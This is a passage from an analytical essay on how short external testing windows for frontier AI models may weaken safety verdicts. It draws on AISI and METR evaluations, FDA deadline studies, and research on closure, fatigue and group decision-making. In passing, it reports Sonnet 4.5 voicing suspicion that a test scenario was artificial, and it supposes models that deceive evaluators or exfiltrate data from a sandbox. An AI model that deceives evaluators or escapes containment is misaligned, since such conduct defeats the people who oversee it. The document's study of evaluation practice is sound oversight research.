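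More time would have helped address this doubt, because evaluators could have made the scenarios more realistic and rerun them to see whether the deception rate stayed at zero. AISI had begun to check its findings by changing key features of its scenarios, and it was still working on their realism when it reported. It had saved time by building on a testing tool that Anthropic lent it before the tool's public release, but any blind spot in the tool could affect both AISI's results and Anthropic's.

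The whole evaluation took longer than the week outsiders had. Anthropic had tested snapshots throughout training, and its staff had used early versions in their own work and reported hundreds of observations. The short window limited the independent evidence. Verdicts on internal use can be faster still. Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos Preview widely after a 24-hour review.

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. They cite METR, a nonprofit evaluator best known for measuring the length of tasks AI models can complete. They also cite AISI, another evaluator, for the view that more time would lead to clearer conclusions. In January 2026, they acknowledged that some recent evaluations had run longer, but found that evaluators still typically got days.

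Evaluators may not be free to publish how long they had to test a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with outside assessors, which make the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI also reviews and approves what assessors publish about unreleased models, which it describes as a check on confidentiality and accuracy. An assessor might therefore need OpenAI's permission to complain publicly about a five-day testing window. Payment is a smaller concern because OpenAI pays assessors regardless of what they find, and some decline the money.

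In the same post, OpenAI describes the access it gave outsiders to GPT-5, which included early snapshots, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some testers, the model's written reasoning. It doesn't say how long they had, but it mentions a "multi-week" review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, and asked outsiders to criticise the method instead of repeating the expensive experiment. Their comments led OpenAI to change the final fine-tuning process, which would have been hard if the reviewers had seen the work only a few days before release.

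### What a longer window allows and costs

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can find obvious weaknesses using public benchmarks, simple prompting and tools they already have. Evaluators usually can't build a scaffold for the particular model in that time, so they may underestimate what it can do. More time mainly guards against false passes, but it also prevents some false fails, because evaluators can repeat a test with an alarming result before they report it.

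Extra days are not all equally useful, because the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a team needs two days to connect its tools to a new model, three to run its tests and two to read the transcripts. On day seven it discovers that a software fault cut off a third of the runs, so the reassuringly low scores may be wrong. With a five-day window, the team would have reported those scores before reading any transcripts. The fault takes two days to repair, so a ten-day window leaves too little time to finish rerunning the tests. With twenty days, the team completes the second round on day fourteen and has six days left to try harder tests. Extra staff could speed up the reading but couldn't start until the tests had produced transcripts.

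Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. If staffing varies, a month with one part-time evaluator could provide less expert work than a week with a team of ten.

The value of extra days also depends on what evaluators can see and do. A team that can only send prompts and read answers can't cover the range of possible inputs, however long it has. A team without access before release must test the public product, where safeguards hide what the model can do and usage limits restrict the number of runs. Information from the developer can help evaluators learn more in a short window. For instance, OpenAI confirmed to METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

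Longer evaluation windows take more of a developer's staff time, because someone has to supervise the access and keep the model secure, and they may delay the release. Developers can avoid most of the delay by starting the outside tests early. If a four-week evaluation begins on a snapshot three weeks before the final model is ready, it delays the release by only one week. But the evaluators then spend most of their time on a version that the developer may still change. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic compared the snapshots with the released model and found no significant differences in the behaviour that it and the outside evaluators had studied. OpenAI gave a similar assurance about o3. In both cases outsiders had to rely on the developer's statement, though they could have repeated a few of their own tests on the final version.

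The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, gives a minimum of 20 business days for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues describe this in one place as a length the Code calls "appropriate" and in another as a requirement for signatories. The difference matters because a developer can depart from guidance more easily than from a requirement.

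AISI had at most seven working days with Sonnet 4.5, about a third of that 20-day minimum. This doesn't establish that Anthropic broke the Code, because Anthropic judged the model a modest enough advance that its own policy did not require a comprehensive assessment. Even 20 days would not always be enough, since the discovery by GPT-4's testers reportedly took two months, about twice as long.

### Evidence from drug approvals

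No data set links the length of AI testing windows to what happened after release. The closest evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has worked to deadlines since 1992, when drug companies began paying fees for faster decisions. The agency promises to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Its average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

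In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported that 14 percent of the pre-deadline drugs later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. A serious problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind of label.

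A few months after the FDA found mistakes in the data, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard government professor, published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* lists them as 15 percent of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others, all approved between 1993 and 2005. Carpenter admitted his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch".

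Those percentages correspond to roughly 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If deadlines made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But with so few cases, small corrections could change this result. If four of the 13 drugs actually belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 11 and 7 percent, and chance could easily explain the gap.

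FDA officials said they couldn't reproduce the original numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the agency's drug centre, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Only 28 percent of approvals fall near a deadline in Carpenter's corrected figures, so the two sides were evidently counting different things.

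*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later and larger study, covered more years and more kinds of safety problem. It found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. With cleaned data and extra variables, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Both sides had already taken positions on the question, as Clark Nardinelli had defended the FDA's in 2008 as one of its economists.

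A drug with ambiguous trial results takes the FDA longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline. It may also be more likely to cause harm whenever the agency approves it. If so, drugs approved near the deadline would be riskier on average even if the deadline didn't make any decision worse.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this problem by studying informal deadlines. They found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved just before these dates had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs regulators rushed most. A holiday falls on the same date for every drug, however hard it is to assess, so the pattern is less likely to result from difficult cases using up their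 time. However, regulators could still be clearing a backlog of doubtful applications before a break. Together, the drug studies make it likely that rushing to meet a date leads to some worse approvals, but the size of the effect is still disputed.

Carpenter and colleagues' explanation fits AI developers well. An agency's missed deadline is visible immediately, while the damage from a poor decision emerges over years, if at all, so an official who responds to the more visible penalty will decide on time. An AI company that postpones a launch also knows immediately what it has lost. The 2012 study also includes evidence from advisory committees that deadlines may shorten the last stage of a review, when regulators discuss warnings and plans for managing risk. Similarly, the GPT-4o testers finished their runs, but the advisory group had little time to consider the results.

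Nobody can infer from the FDA figures that an AI model tested in a hurry is three times as likely to be unsafe, because AI releases differ from drug approvals in how they are reviewed, corrected and monitored. FDA reviewers have months to examine trials that another organisation has completed, whereas AI developers judge their own products and may give outsiders a week. A developer can also tighten safeguards or withdraw a hosted model within hours, which limits the harm from some false passes, but neither step helps once people have downloaded the model or someone has used it to cause serious damage. Doctors and companies report drugs' side effects to regulators, but no comparable system collects reports of harm from AI models, so a false pass could go unnoticed for longer.

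Showing that deadlines cause some errors would not settle whether to have deadlines either. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits of faster decisions could outweigh the harm. For an AI model, those benefits are part of D.

### Whether automation makes short windows sufficient

OpenAI defends its shorter testing windows by citing automation, and the argument has some merit. Automated tests can run overnight and on many snapshots, so evaluators can gather much of the evidence before the final model is ready. Automation is also the only practical way to look for very rare failures. Nobody could read 30,000 transcripts in a week, or even in six months, but software can run the tests and flag suspicious transcripts.

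Sonnet 4.5 is a favourable case because Anthropic had good tests, safeguards ready to use and a model that scored well below the limits for the next tier of safeguards. It therefore had little reason to wait for more evidence about capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests to assess the model's dangerous capabilities and said that this allowed a "timely" decision. Its policy at the time required a comprehensive assessment only for a "notably more capable" model, defined as one with either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of how much computing went into training) or six months of accumulated improvements in how people use and adapt the model. Sonnet 4.5 met neither condition. Anthropic had not established whether the model needed the existing tier, AI Safety Level 3, so it applied those protections as a precaution.

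By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely mainly on test scores for its verdict on Opus 4.6, and running the same tests faster would not have helped. Other work is also hard to automate, because the specialised misuse tests that OpenAI reportedly neglected need custom data and outside experts, and people have to devise new kinds of tests.

Automated results can also raise questions that take people a long time to answer. When one AI model probed Sonnet 4.5 in simulated conversations, Sonnet 4.5 refused or voiced suspicion about the scenario in roughly 13 percent of transcripts. A second model graded the conversations and could count such remarks, but it could not determine how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved without the suspicion. Anthropic took the finding as an urgent sign that it needed more realistic scenarios, which people have to design and check. It also acknowledged that the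 grading model's judgment calls made the scores less certain.

Automation shortens the part of an evaluation that was already easiest to speed up. According to Windows Central, OpenAI used the time it saved to shorten the testing window. It could instead have kept the window the same length and given testers the extra days to work on questions they couldn't answer with automated tests.

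## Time pressure, fatigue and early closure

A short testing window limits how much evidence evaluators can gather, and it may also affect how they judge the evidence they have. An evaluator with two days left may accept less proof than usual, which can be sensible, but may also start to dismiss results that don't fit, which a deadline doesn't justify.

### Haste as a lower bar

People make more mistakes when they hurry, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. In a typical experiment, someone watches a cloud of moving dots and decides whether most of them are drifting left or right. In the standard explanation, the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a boundary for one of the two answers, much as Wald's test adds up the evidence from each run. Someone in a hurry sets the boundaries closer to the starting point, so they decide sooner, but noise is more likely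 to lead them to the wrong answer.

In the simplest version, the person starts out undecided and evidence arrives at a steady average rate. If they answer once the odds favour one side by B to 1, they are wrong 1/(B + 1) of the time, and their average decision time is proportional to ln B × (B − 1)/(B + 1). Answering at 19 to 1 gives an error rate of 5 percent. Answering at 4 to 1 takes 69 percent less time but raises the error rate to 20 percent. Waiting for 99 to 1 lowers the error rate to 1 percent but takes 70 percent longer than answering at 19 to 1.

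An evaluator who lowers the threshold for stopping in this way reaches an earlier, less firm verdict but still gives every result its proper weight. If they stop at odds of 4 to 1, they should say they are about 80 percent sure and remain as open to a worrying result the next day as the evidence warrants. It is an error to claim 95 percent confidence at those odds, to leave out an awkward result, or to pass a model whose estimated risk is still above the release limit.

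### The wish for a firm answer

Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, define the need for closure as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. It varies from person to person, and circumstances can raise or lower it. Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, stresses that someone in this state prefers any firm answer over confusion or ambiguity. He contrasts this with wanting a particular answer, as a mother does when she hopes her child did well in an exam. *Motivated Thinking* makes the same distinction between "nondirectional" and "directional" motives.

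Both motives can be present in a safety evaluation. A manager with a launch planned for Thursday wants a pass. An evaluator who has worked three weekends in a row may just want the question settled, and would accept a clear fail almost as gladly as a pass.

Kruglanski and Webster describe two tendencies that follow from the need for closure. Urgency is the tendency to reach an answer as soon as possible, and permanence is the tendency to keep it. They call the resulting behaviours "seizing" and "freezing". In the earlier example of two teams, North might have passed the model on day three out of urgency and refused to reopen the verdict on day twelve out of permanence.

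According to Kruglanski, the need for closure rises when an answer brings benefits, as it does under a deadline, or when noise, a dull task, tiredness or alcohol makes further thinking unpleasant. The need is also stronger when people have to give a judgment than when they are free to have no opinion. It falls when people fear a mistake with serious consequences, expect to justify their decision, or enjoy the task. As an example of enjoyment, Kruglanski mentions the statistical consultant who answers a simple question with an elaborate analysis because the search interests him more than the answer.

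A release deadline, repetitive transcripts and the obligation to give a verdict should all raise a safety evaluator's need for closure. But knowing that a false pass could do great harm and that colleagues may challenge the report should lower it. We therefore can't predict from the theory alone whether a given evaluator will decide too soon.

Asking evaluators whether they tested enough may not help either. Kruglanski argues that these motives work outside awareness, so people who considered very little and people who considered a great deal may both feel they did just enough. If so, the OpenAI team member who said one week was sufficient for GPT-4o and the colleague who said the process had failed could both have been sincere. Their opinions can't establish whether the testing was adequate.

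### Early closure and similar errors

Early closure means settling on a verdict before considering obtainable evidence that could have changed it. It is easy to confuse with other ways of reaching the same verdict. Suppose an evaluator, Mara, starts with a 10 percent estimate that a model is unsafe and may pass it only if her estimate is below 1 percent. She gets three reassuring results, each three times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, so her estimate should fall to 0.4 percent. Then she gets a worrying result that is ten times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. Her estimate should rise to about 4 percent, so she should fail the model.

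If Mara writes "pass" after the third result and never opens the fourth, that is early closure. She might have written "fail" just as readily if the first three results had been alarming. Early closure can be reasonable when the next result would take two months to obtain and is unlikely to change the verdict, but Mara already had the fourth result in her inbox.

Mara might instead read all four results but search for flaws only in the one she dislikes. She finds a possible software fault and decides that an unsafe model is only twice as likely as a safe one to produce the fourth result. Her estimate is then 0.8 percent, and she passes the model. This is confirmation bias, which favours what someone already believes or hopes, and it could happen even if Mara spent a week looking for the fault.

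She might also accept the fourth result at face value but adjust her earlier estimate too little, and end at 0.9 percent. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it can happen even when the starting number is irrelevant. Kruglanski gives the example of people whose estimates of the share of UN members that are African shift towards a number from a roulette wheel.

Finally, Mara might work out the correct 4 percent and fail the model while saying that it is probably safe. She might also name the test that would change her mind. This is deliberate precaution, even if a colleague accuses her of panicking over one bad result. She has considered everything and failed the model because a false pass would be much worse than a false fail.

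Early closure, confirmation bias and anchoring all produce the same "pass" from the same four results, so nobody can tell from the verdict which one caused it. They can also occur together. In three studies by Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), an initial leaning changed how people interpreted new information about a single option, which then affected their decisions. An evaluator who leans towards "pass" on day three may therefore read every later result and still give it too little weight.

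An experiment by Ditto and Lopez, which Kruglanski describes, shows how wanting a particular answer affects the search for flaws. The experimenters told participants that they had an enzyme, which was fictitious. They told some that it protected against pancreatic disease and others that it made the disease more likely. When asked about recent irregularities in their lives that might have distorted the test, the participants who had received bad news listed more.

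In a later experiment, Ditto and colleagues also told participants that unusual blood sugar could cause a false reading. They told some people that such errors were fairly likely and others that they were unlikely. Participants who received bad news considered the test less accurate when told errors were likely. Participants who received good news rated it equally accurate in both cases.

The equivalent in model testing would be to check for software faults only after an alarming score. A fault that produces reassuringly low scores would then go undetected, because nobody would have a reason to look for it.

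### Time pressure and first impressions

In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) tested whether time pressure makes people rely on what they learn first. They ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 women training as teachers. The experiments covered first impressions of a person, ethnic stereotypes and anchoring on numbers.

A primacy effect in first impressions means that what people learn first about someone influences them more than what they learn later. Researchers test for it by giving people favourable and unfavourable information about someone and varying which comes first. Kruglanski and Freund put some participants under time pressure and told others that they would have to account for their judgments. Kruglanski reports that the primacy effect was larger under time pressure and smaller under accountability.

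Kruglanski and Freund also expected time pressure to affect people who feared evaluation more than people who didn't. This makes sense if people who don't fear evaluation rely on early information even without a deadline. AI developers' evaluators are accountable, so if Kruglanski and Freund were right, a deadline could undo much of the care that accountability produces.

In *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (1985), Freund, Kruglanski and Schpitzajzen repeated the test in three more experiments. They varied the methods, for example by changing how much a mistaken judgment would harm the person being judged, and reported strong support for their hypotheses. The agreement across methods is reassuring, but both papers come from the same research group.

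Other researchers have found that people can give more weight to later information. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* reports a preregistered study in which the researchers predicted, before collecting data, that people would stick to the outcome of a small first study when a larger one contradicted it. Undergraduates and academics instead gave more weight to the study they saw last, because a failed replication reduced their trust in an effect more than a failed first experiment did.

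Marsh and Ahn (2006), in *Order effects in contingency learning*, review a similar conflict in research on how people learn causes, where one earlier paper reported a primacy effect and another reported the reverse. They suggest that people form a hypothesis from the first evidence and then adjust it too little. If so, people who don't form a hypothesis early should show a weaker primacy effect.

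The academics' task of combining research results is much closer to AI evaluation than the students' task of judging a stranger. The academics' behaviour suggests that evaluators might give a worrying result on the last day more attention than it deserves. But the study of academics examined the order of results, not haste, so it doesn't contradict the finding that time pressure strengthens any existing primacy effect.

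### When pressure makes people easier to persuade

The need for closure can make people more or less open to others' views, depending on whether they have already made up their minds. Kruglanski, Webster and Klem showed this in 1993 with a mock jury, as Kruglanski recounts. Each participant read about a lawsuit between an airline and a lumber company. Half also received a legal analysis that favoured one side, which gave them grounds for a firm opinion. Participants then discussed the verdict with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters and argued for the other side. For some pairs, a noisy printer ran throughout, which was meant to make thinking more tiring.

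Among participants without the legal analysis, those in the noisy room argued for less time and shifted further towards their partner's view. Among participants with the analysis, those in the noisy room were harder to persuade. A second study replaced the noise with a questionnaire measuring people's usual need for closure and found the same pattern.

Vermeir, Van Kenhove and Hendrickx found something similar in a simulated shop, where people repeatedly chose a brand of detergent or margarine. Shoppers with a high need for closure looked up more product information before settling on a consistent rule, such as buying the cheapest, than after. Those with a low need for closure showed no such difference, and fewer of them settled on a rule.

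If evaluators behave like the mock jurors, the information they receive first strongly affects their verdicts. A tired evaluator who has no opinion yet may accept the first competent summary with a verdict of "below the threshold". An evaluator who read that summary a week ago may resist a colleague who has since found a problem with it.

Haste can make a team stick to a fail in the same way. Suppose the first automated run shows a model breaking into a protected computer, and the team writes "fail". Two days later, an engineer finds that someone had left the password in the test files. Under pressure, the team may dismiss this as an excuse and keep its verdict. The need for closure doesn't favour either answer, so any general tendency towards passes must have another cause, such as early results that are mostly reassuring or managers who want to launch.

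### Faster and more confident

Kruglanski reports that people in a hurry are often more confident in their answers. This suggests that they aren't merely accepting weaker evidence, which should make them less confident. His group found this after raising the need for closure with time pressure, noise and dull tasks, and after telling participants that clear-cut opinions were desirable.

Kruglanski's explanation is that people under pressure think of fewer alternatives, so their chosen answer has less competition. In *What makes you so sure?* (1987), Mayseless and Kruglanski found that participants came up with more hypotheses when they feared being wrong, and fewer when they had a strong need for a definite answer. Kruglanski suggests that stubborn people can become committed to a view because the alternatives never occurred to them, rather than committing first and then dismissing the alternatives.

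The need for closure also affects what evidence people look for. In a 1988 experiment by Kruglanski and Mayseless, participants had to judge whether someone was an architect. Those with a high need for closure preferred to ask about features typical of architects, such as creativity or an interest in how things look. Those who wanted to avoid closure preferred to ask about features that would distinguish an architect from, for example, a painter, who is also likely to be creative. Mathematical ability would distinguish the two better than creativity.

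Low scores in a capability test are like creativity in this experiment. They are typical of a model that lacks a dangerous ability, but a capable model also gets them when the testers' scaffold is poor. Ten more low scores with the same scaffold add little evidence, while one run with a better scaffold could distinguish between the two explanations. An evaluator who never considered that the scaffold might be poor will do the ten runs and become more confident after each one that the model lacks the ability.

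Psychologists disagree about how far such motives can bias a judgment. Ziva Kunda argued that they bias people when the evidence is ambiguous but not when it is clear. On her view, the need for closure should matter most for in-between results, such as a 65 percent score on Anthropic's virology tasks. Kruglanski replies that motives also influence whether people see evidence as ambiguous, and points to patients who deny a terminal diagnosis. On either view, a verdict like the one on Opus 4.6 and automated research could be biased.

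### From students to safety teams

None of these experiments involved AI evaluators. A student judging a stranger in a laboratory has little expertise and nothing at stake. A safety evaluator usually has expertise and a stake in the result, keeps written records and may work on the question for weeks, all of which should reduce early closure. But a launch date that the whole company is waiting for may put more pressure on an evaluator than the noisy printer or few minutes of time pressure used in the experiments.

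The accounts of GPT-4o's testing are closer to the real setting. They show that staff felt pressed for time, but not whether anyone gave less weight to a late result or became more confident than the evidence allowed. To find that out, researchers would need to compare evaluators who saw the same results under different deadlines.

Auditors are a better comparison than students because they are trained professionals who examine evidence and state whether a company's accounts meet a standard, and their firms limit their hours for each task. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, surveyed senior audit staff at large accountancy firms in Ireland. Staff who considered their time budgets harder to meet reported more behaviour that lowers audit quality, such as accepting a client's weak explanation, reviewing documents superficially and signing off a step without completing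 it.

Time pressure can lead to early verdicts in two ways. Some people stop noticing what they have left out, which is the unconscious process Kruglanski describes. Others, such as an auditor who signs off an unfinished step, know what they have left out but don't say so. Accountability may help with the first problem, but it could worsen the second if staff fear blame for missing the deadline.

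Auditors in the survey also worked hours they didn't record. A manager who sees only the recorded hours will conclude that the budget was sufficient and set a similar one next year. The same could happen at an AI developer if evaluators finish a one-week test by working nights.

The survey depends on what auditors admitted, and people who dislike their budgets may also be more willing to admit poor work. *Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (Lambert, Jones and colleagues, 2017) instead examined a rule change. US regulators had shortened the deadline for larger companies' annual reports from 90 days to 75, and then to 60 for the largest. The quality of reported earnings declined where the new deadlines cut into the time for the audit. Earnings quality is an indirect measure of an auditor's judgment, because the company's own accountants had less time too. Still, the auditors didn't choose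 the new deadlines, so the result is less likely to reflect who they were or how they felt about their budgets.

### Tired judges and tired students

Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, compared students who had just sat a long final exam with students who were not fatigued. The tired students showed a stronger primacy effect when forming an impression of someone. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the students accountable for their impressions.

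Webster and colleagues considered two explanations. Tiredness might make thinking feel like more effort and so raise people's need for closure, or it might reduce their mental capacity. The effect of accountability favours the first explanation, since the tired students could evidently still use the later information when they had a reason to. But their capacity might have been reduced and they compensated by trying harder. An exam also brings stress and relief, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate tiredness.

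Accountability removed the effect of fatigue in this study, whereas Kruglanski and Freund had expected time pressure to affect people most when they feared evaluation. This may be because extra effort can make up for tiredness but not for a lack of time.

The best-known evidence about fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. At the start of a session, judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 percent of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a food break. The researchers suggested that judges who have made many decisions in a row tend to choose the easier option, in this case leaving the prisoner in jail.

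Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, objected that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer were usually heard last before a break, and they were less likely to get parole whatever the time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they took legal representation into account.

In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that the way judges plan their sessions could produce much of the decline in favourable rulings, even if no one gets tired. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be short ones, and these are mostly refusals. Fatigue may have played some part, but the fall from 65 percent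 to nearly zero is far too large to be a measure of its effect.

Psychologists often explained results like these with ego depletion, the theory that self-control uses up a limited resource. Large replications have not supported it. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06. These results remove the main theoretical reason to expect a few decisions to impair someone's judgment, but the experiments used short tasks, so they don't show that a twelve-hour day leaves it unharmed.

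Studies of medical staff at work give mixed results. Linder and colleagues (2014) found that doctors prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics as a clinic session went on. Allan and colleagues (2019) found that the longer nurses on a Scottish telephone helpline had gone without a break, the more often they sent callers to see another health professional the same day. However, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) preregistered their tests on a large set of calls to Swedish telephone nurses and found no evidence of decision fatigue. The Swedish result deserves more weight than the earlier ones because preregistration gave the researchers less freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data.

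If there is such an effect, its direction probably depends on which option is easier. Refusing parole was easier for the judges and referring callers to someone else was easier for the Scottish nurses, but both options were also the cautious ones. In a safety evaluation, a pass may be easier because a fail means more meetings and an angry product team. But if the rules require a written argument for every pass, a tired evaluator might prefer to fail the model. A developer with exhausted staff should therefore ask which verdict involves less work before guessing which error they are likely to make.

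### Reading the thousandth transcript

Besides causing general tiredness, long reviews reduce vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. Researchers have studied vigilance since the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran experiments for the Royal Air Force. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

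People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner, which is a small-scale form of early closure.

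Unlike someone watching a dial, a person reading transcripts can go back, take a break or ask a colleague, and has to follow an argument rather than spot a visual signal. But like a dial watcher who rarely sees a signal, a reviewer who has read 300 harmless transcripts has reason to expect that the next will be harmless too. A model's misbehaviour may also be easy to miss because it takes up one line in fifty pages.

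Missed failures weaken the evidence for a pass. In the earlier example of Wald's test, 72 clean runs favoured a failure rate of 1 percent over one of 5 percent by 19.5 to 1. Suppose a reviewer has a 30 percent chance of missing each failure, independently of the others. A model that fails in 5 percent of runs will then appear to fail in only 3.5 percent, and one that fails in 1 percent will appear to fail in 0.7 percent. As a result, 72 apparently clean transcripts favour the acceptable rate by only 7.8 to 1, and the team needs 103 to reach the original standard.

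The team can estimate this error by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewer finds. Software that flags suspicious passages also helps, because failures are more common among the transcripts the reviewer then reads. But the software may miss a kind of failure that nobody programmed it to find, and the reviewer will never see those transcripts.

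## Group discussion, dissent and agreement

A team's verdict may not reflect a failure that one reviewer noticed in a transcript. Teams decide based on what their members mention, believe and are willing to defend, which can differ from what their combined evidence supports. Most research on this comes from experiments with students, but the space shuttle Challenger launch and a staff survey at Anthropic show professionals settling real safety questions.

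### Three results that form one failure

Suppose Ines, Tom and Farid must judge whether a model could smuggle data out of a secure test environment. Each starts with a 10 percent estimate that it could, and they may pass the model only if the estimate falls below 1 percent. All three have read the same four reassuring results, each of which is twice as likely if the model can't smuggle data out as if it can. Together, these results lower the estimate to 0.7 percent.

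Each reviewer also knows something the others don't. Ines saw the model find a password in a settings file, Tom noticed that one of its tools leaves no log, and Farid discovered that the environment lets some outgoing traffic through. On its own, each detail is only 1.2 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, so each reviewer puts the probability of danger at 0.8 percent and votes to pass.

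Together, the details form a complete route for taking data out, because the password opens the data, the unlogged tool copies it and the traffic gap lets it out. If this combination is 30 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the team should estimate a 17 percent chance that the model is dangerous and fail it.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, meaning that the information everyone has favours one answer but the group's combined information favours another. The problem can't be detected from the 3–0 vote, and a formula that treats the votes as independent makes it worse by counting the four shared results three times. Each reviewer's evidence raised the odds in favour of safety from 9:1 to 120:1, and applying that shift three times gives odds of about 21,000:1. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example in which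 three people all know the same two incriminating facts and each knows a different exonerating one. Each would vote guilty, although the group as a whole knows more exonerating facts than incriminating ones.

Listing all seven results would not be enough for Ines, Tom and Farid either. The count would still be four to three for a pass, so someone has to notice that the three worrying results fit together.

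### Why groups miss what only one member knows

A fact is more likely to come up in discussion when several reviewers know it. If each of three reviewers independently has a 50 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a fact known to only one. If each reviewer also knows one fact that the others don't, all three of those facts come up in only one meeting in eight.

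Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students discuss three fictional candidates for student president and choose one. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the rest, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, although the group as a whole had his complete profile. The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have different information.

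Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 percent chose candidate A, compared with 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion mostly strengthened members' existing preferences. In one version of the experiment, support for the inferior candidate B rose from 61 percent of members before discussion to 75 percent after. Across all conditions, 24 of the 25 groups that started with a 3–1 split chose the majority's candidate. All seven of the divided-information groups that chose A happened to start with at least two members who preferred him.

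Later research has confirmed the effect. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies, and *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided. If "eight times" refers to odds and 80 percent of fully informed groups solve a task, 33 percent of groups with divided information would solve it. If it refers to probability, 10 percent would.

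More discussion doesn't necessarily help. A University of Missouri–St. Louis course page describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, in which groups that talked more tended to share less of the information that only some members had. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that the quality of three-person groups' decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, groups also repeat shared arguments more often than unshared ones, so a meeting can sound thorough while members keep discussing the same few results.

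These failures can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the experimenters gave members common goals and paid them for good decisions, but groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. People also give less weight to information that goes against their initial preference, so some groups fail even after everyone has heard all the relevant information.

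AI evaluators have some advantages over these students, whose candidate descriptions Stasser and Titus took away before the discussion. Evaluators can keep their notes and circulate written reports for days. But specialisation produces hidden profiles. Separate teams assessed Opus 4.6 for biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and a team that summarises weeks of testing has to decide which small anomalies to leave out. Tom's missing log, for example, might seem too minor to include in a report on biology.

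### Conformity and cascades

People sometimes withhold what they know because everyone else disagrees. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors in about 37 percent of their answers, although a quarter never did. Conformity fell sharply when one actor gave the right answer. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found a rate of 33 percent. There was little doubt about which lines matched, so an evaluator who disagrees with colleagues about an ambiguous transcript has more reason than Asch's participants did to think the others may be right.

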